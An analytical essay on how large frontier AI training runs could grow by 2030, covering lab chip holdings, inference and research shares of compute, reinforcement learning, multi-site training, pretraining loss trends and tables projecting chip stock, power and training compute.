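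The share needed by 2030 depends heavily on run length. The earlier projection of a rise from 2.5% to 40% in five years assumes that runs stay the same length. If runs became 1.4 times longer each year, a share of 7% would be enough, but a three-month run would grow to 16 months over those five years, nearly twice Epoch AI's 8.6-month limit.

### How many chips each lab has

Few developers could use 10% of the world's chips for one run, because few have that many. Epoch AI estimates the computing power available to the five best-equipped labs, in H100-equivalents:

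| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 635,000 | 3.1× |
| Total | 1.46 million | 6.14 million | 4.2× |

The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable because the company disclosed how much power its data centres use. The DeepMind figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.6 million. Google has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, but not how it divides the rest between DeepMind and products such as advertising.

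In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold were running. Cloud companies used up to another 5% to offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. DeepMind and Meta's lab probably had about 15% between them, so the five labs together had less than half.

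If 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the time, a training run using 10% of them would have needed 1.6 million. That equals all of DeepMind's computing power, or more than 90% of OpenAI's. Google as a whole had about 3.4 million in operation, so it could have supplied the 1.6 million by taking chips from its cloud customers and its other products.

### When the labs run out of room

You's example, in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it each year while the world's triples, gives a date for when the leading labs run out of room:

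**share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t***

The two companies' combined share of the world's chips reaches 36% after two years, 63% after four and 84% after five. If the example starts at the end of 2025, they would have every chip in the world by mid-2031. They would struggle to get enough chips before then, because other customers have reserved many of the remaining ones under long contracts.

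When the room to keep growing this fast runs out depends mostly on how fast the world's stock of chips grows. At the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would run out in the autumn of 2029. If the stock only doubles each year, which is close to what current chip factory plans allow, it would run out in the spring of 2028. In You's analysis, it would also run out sooner if four or five labs were growing this fast. If five labs together started with 40% of the world's stock, and their share of the chips quadrupled in number each year while the world's stock tripled, they would have all of it by early 2029.

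OpenAI already expects the power capacity of its data centres to grow somewhat more slowly. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold before.

Labs have also started renting chips from one another. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, and Google agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs from October 2026. Deals like these can make one lab's next training run larger without increasing the leading labs' total supply of chips.

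### Customers and experiments

According to Epoch AI, reported figures from large developers suggest that they have used 60–80% of their computing power for inference. Epoch AI does not expect inference to crowd out training, because a better-trained model can produce answers of the same quality with less computation. Even if a developer had to increase training compute 100,000-fold to cut inference compute tenfold, it should still give training about a fifth of its computing power.

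That argument is about how to divide a fixed amount of computing power, and it is weaker when customers will pay almost any price for more. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for the use of 110,000 GPUs, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s if they are Blackwells. At that price, a company that used as many chips as GPT-6 Astra did for five months would give up about $4.1 billion in rent. By comparison, all of Grok 4's training cost an estimated $500 million. The chip shortage has inflated the price, but while the shortage lasts, even a company that owns its chips has a strong reason to keep training runs small.

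The remaining chips have to be split between experiments and the final training run. About half of OpenAI's computing spending in 2025 went to research and development, and Epoch AI equates that half to roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. Astra's 250,000 H100-equivalents would be 28% of that during the run, or 14% of all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Meta was about as cautious. It built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would train frontier models on it. But the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for the never-released Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. That was about 13% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Meta devoted to frontier AI at the end of 2024.

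xAI seems to have concentrated its chips much more. Grok 4's training compute is about what 200,000 H100s could do in ten weeks of 16-bit training at 40% utilisation, and 200,000 was nearly everything the company had at the end of 2024. xAI also had fewer customers to serve, since it probably spent less on inference than on research that year. Now that SpaceX can rent the same chips to Anthropic and Google, a repeat would cost it much more.

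Experiments can be as valuable as a bigger run because they show developers how to get better results from the same compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7.

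Their largest models used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of what OpenAI used for Astra, so gains at the frontier could be quite different. But if they are at all similar, a lab that uses chips to find better training data may gain as much as one that makes its next run ten times larger.

### Reinforcement learning

Much of the compute in reinforcement learning is used to generate attempts at problems, and some is used to simulate the environment or run another model as a judge. All of this counts as training compute, but much of it resembles inference, which makes it easier to spread over many sites and different kinds of chip.

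The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

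Larger pretraining runs do not explain much of this. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same effect in reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable reasoning models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this also applies to the leading closed models.

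Some developers expected reinforcement learning and other post-training to soon use as much compute as pretraining. That could double a model's total training compute once without a larger pretraining run. After that, the total can keep growing at its old pace only if pretraining and post-training compute both grow at that pace.

### Training at several sites

One very large data centre can supply a training run with 2.5% of the world's AI chips, but not 10%. Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents are 2.8% of the 53 million that manufacturers will have sold by the end of 2026 if sales stay on trend. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million in January 2028, which would be about 3.5% of the world's stock if that stock doubles in 2027. A run using 10% of the stock would need about three sites of Hyperion's size.

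Google reported training Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, before Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. The method clearly works at the scale of those models. Developers have not published enough to show how much it slows training, or whether the slowdown grows when each site has millions of chips.

Differences between chips may be a bigger obstacle than distance. In pretraining, all the chips have to finish each step together, so using one kind is much easier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, with Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs making up the rest. Anthropic's largest site at the time, in Indiana, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2, or 40% of the company's total.

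Security is another reason to keep a run in one place, because a company has to protect the model's parameters at every site that stores a copy. Epoch AI suggests that securing several clusters and encrypting the traffic between them might be enough.

### Whether larger pretraining runs are still worthwhile

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is the best public evidence on this question. Cotra and Denain found that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. An unreleased OpenAI model has since reached a loss of 0.732, according to *OpenAI publishes internal model data* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times.

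Steady growth in compute would not normally produce this pattern. Each tenfold increase in compute usually lowers loss by less than the one before, so the decline should gradually slow. OpenAI must have increased its compute unusually fast, improved its data and methods, or both.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the record as confirmation that pretraining still brings improvements. The earlier years also support this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss was about the same as that of the much newer GPT-5.5. A bigger pretraining run lowered loss in 2025, but OpenAI got more useful models at the time by spending its compute on post-training.

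gw estimates that five or six months passed between the OpenAI model that began the rapid decline in loss, around March 2026, and the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates usually put the longest runs at three to four months, so OpenAI could have fitted in at least one much larger run of that length, or several that overlapped, as it took up computing power it had not been using. If that explains the rapid decline, loss will probably fall more slowly once the spare capacity is gone.

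The sharp bend in the record could also come partly from how it was measured. The sample of code was small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the measurement produced the bend, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

OpenAI's recent pretraining runs have succeeded, which makes it more likely that the company will keep making them larger. Their success is much weaker evidence that one enormous run works better than several smaller ones combined with more reinforcement learning.

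Pachocki published the data to support a proposal that could hold back pretraining even if chips are plentiful. Labs would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in relying on loss, because labs would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder and could use the wait to find better training methods. Ivanov calculates that a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, if the result for downloadable models also holds for closed ones.

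### Estimates for the end of 2030

The first table projects the stock of AI chips at three constant growth rates, starting from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. It also gives the growth needed to reach the same totals from the 53 million expected at the end of 2026, because the stock has grown faster this year than any of the three rates.

| Growth per year from 2025 | Stock at the end of 2030 | Growth per year needed from 2026 | Power for the whole stock |
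|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 152 million | 1.3× | 93 GW |
| 2× | 640 million | 1.9× | 250 GW |
| 2.5× | 1.95 billion | 2.5× | 620 GW |

The power column shows the power needed if every chip is running and efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, as in the earlier power estimates for the chip production cases.

At 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs about 1.04 × 10²² 8-bit operations in five months. The second table applies this figure to runs that use 2.5% and 10% of the stock. It assumes the developer trains on chips sold in 2029, which should need about 330 watts per H100-equivalent. The last column compares each result with Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026.

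| Stock | Share used | H100-equivalents in the run | Training compute (FLOP) | Power for the run | Growth per year since Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 million | 2.5% | 3.8 million | 4 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 GW | 2.4× |
| 152 million | 10% | 15 million | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 5 GW | 3.3× |
| 640 million | 2.5% | 16 million | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 5 GW | 3.3× |
| 640 million | 10% | 64 million | 6.7 × 10²⁹ | 21 GW | 4.6× |
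| 1.95 billion | 2.5% | 49 million | 5 × 10²⁹ | 16 GW | 4.3× |
| 1.95 billion | 10% | 195 million | 2 × 10³⁰ | 64 GW | 6.0× |

Only the two rows with a stock of 152 million H100-equivalents fit the IEA's projection, which converts to about 90 GW for AI in 2030. But that stock is implausibly small, because it assumes manufacturers will sell an average of only 25 million H100-equivalents a year from 2027 to 2030, fewer than they are selling in 2026. Even if AI spending halved in 2027 and never recovered, the stock would probably exceed 152 million.

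Running the 640 million chips assumed in some rows would take far more power than the IEA expects, and more than EPRI's highest projection of 140 GW. That number is close to the middle case for chip production, but companies could power that many chips only if they keep building power supplies much faster than the forecasters expect.

No forecast of power or chip production supports the last two rows. Running at 70% of capacity on average, 1.95 billion H100-equivalents would use about 3,800 terawatt-hours a year. That would add about 14% to the 26,300 terawatt-hours that Epoch AI expects the world to use for everything other than AI in 2030.

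A stock of around 400 million seems more likely than any of the three. If owners scrap the chips sold before 2026, it would need about 150 GW, slightly more than EPRI's highest projection. A training run using 2.5% of the stock would reach 10²⁹ FLOP, and one using 5% would reach the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI estimated in 2024 would be feasible by 2030.

A training run's share of the world's chips is the developer's share multiplied by the fraction of its chips it uses for the run. If the leading developer had 30% of the world's chips in 2030, roughly twice OpenAI's recent share, and used 14% of them for one run, as OpenAI may have done for Astra, the run would use about 4% of the world's chips. To reach 10%, the developer would have to use a third of its chips. It might do that if chips became plentiful and cheap to rent, or if it expected one model to put it far ahead of its competitors.

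The results also depend on how long the run lasts. With the same chips, a run of three and a half months, in line with recent outside estimates, would lower every result by 30%, while a run of 8.6 months would raise them all by about 70%. For a developer that cannot get more chips, training for longer would be the simplest way to reach 10²⁹ FLOP, as long as it could accept a later release.
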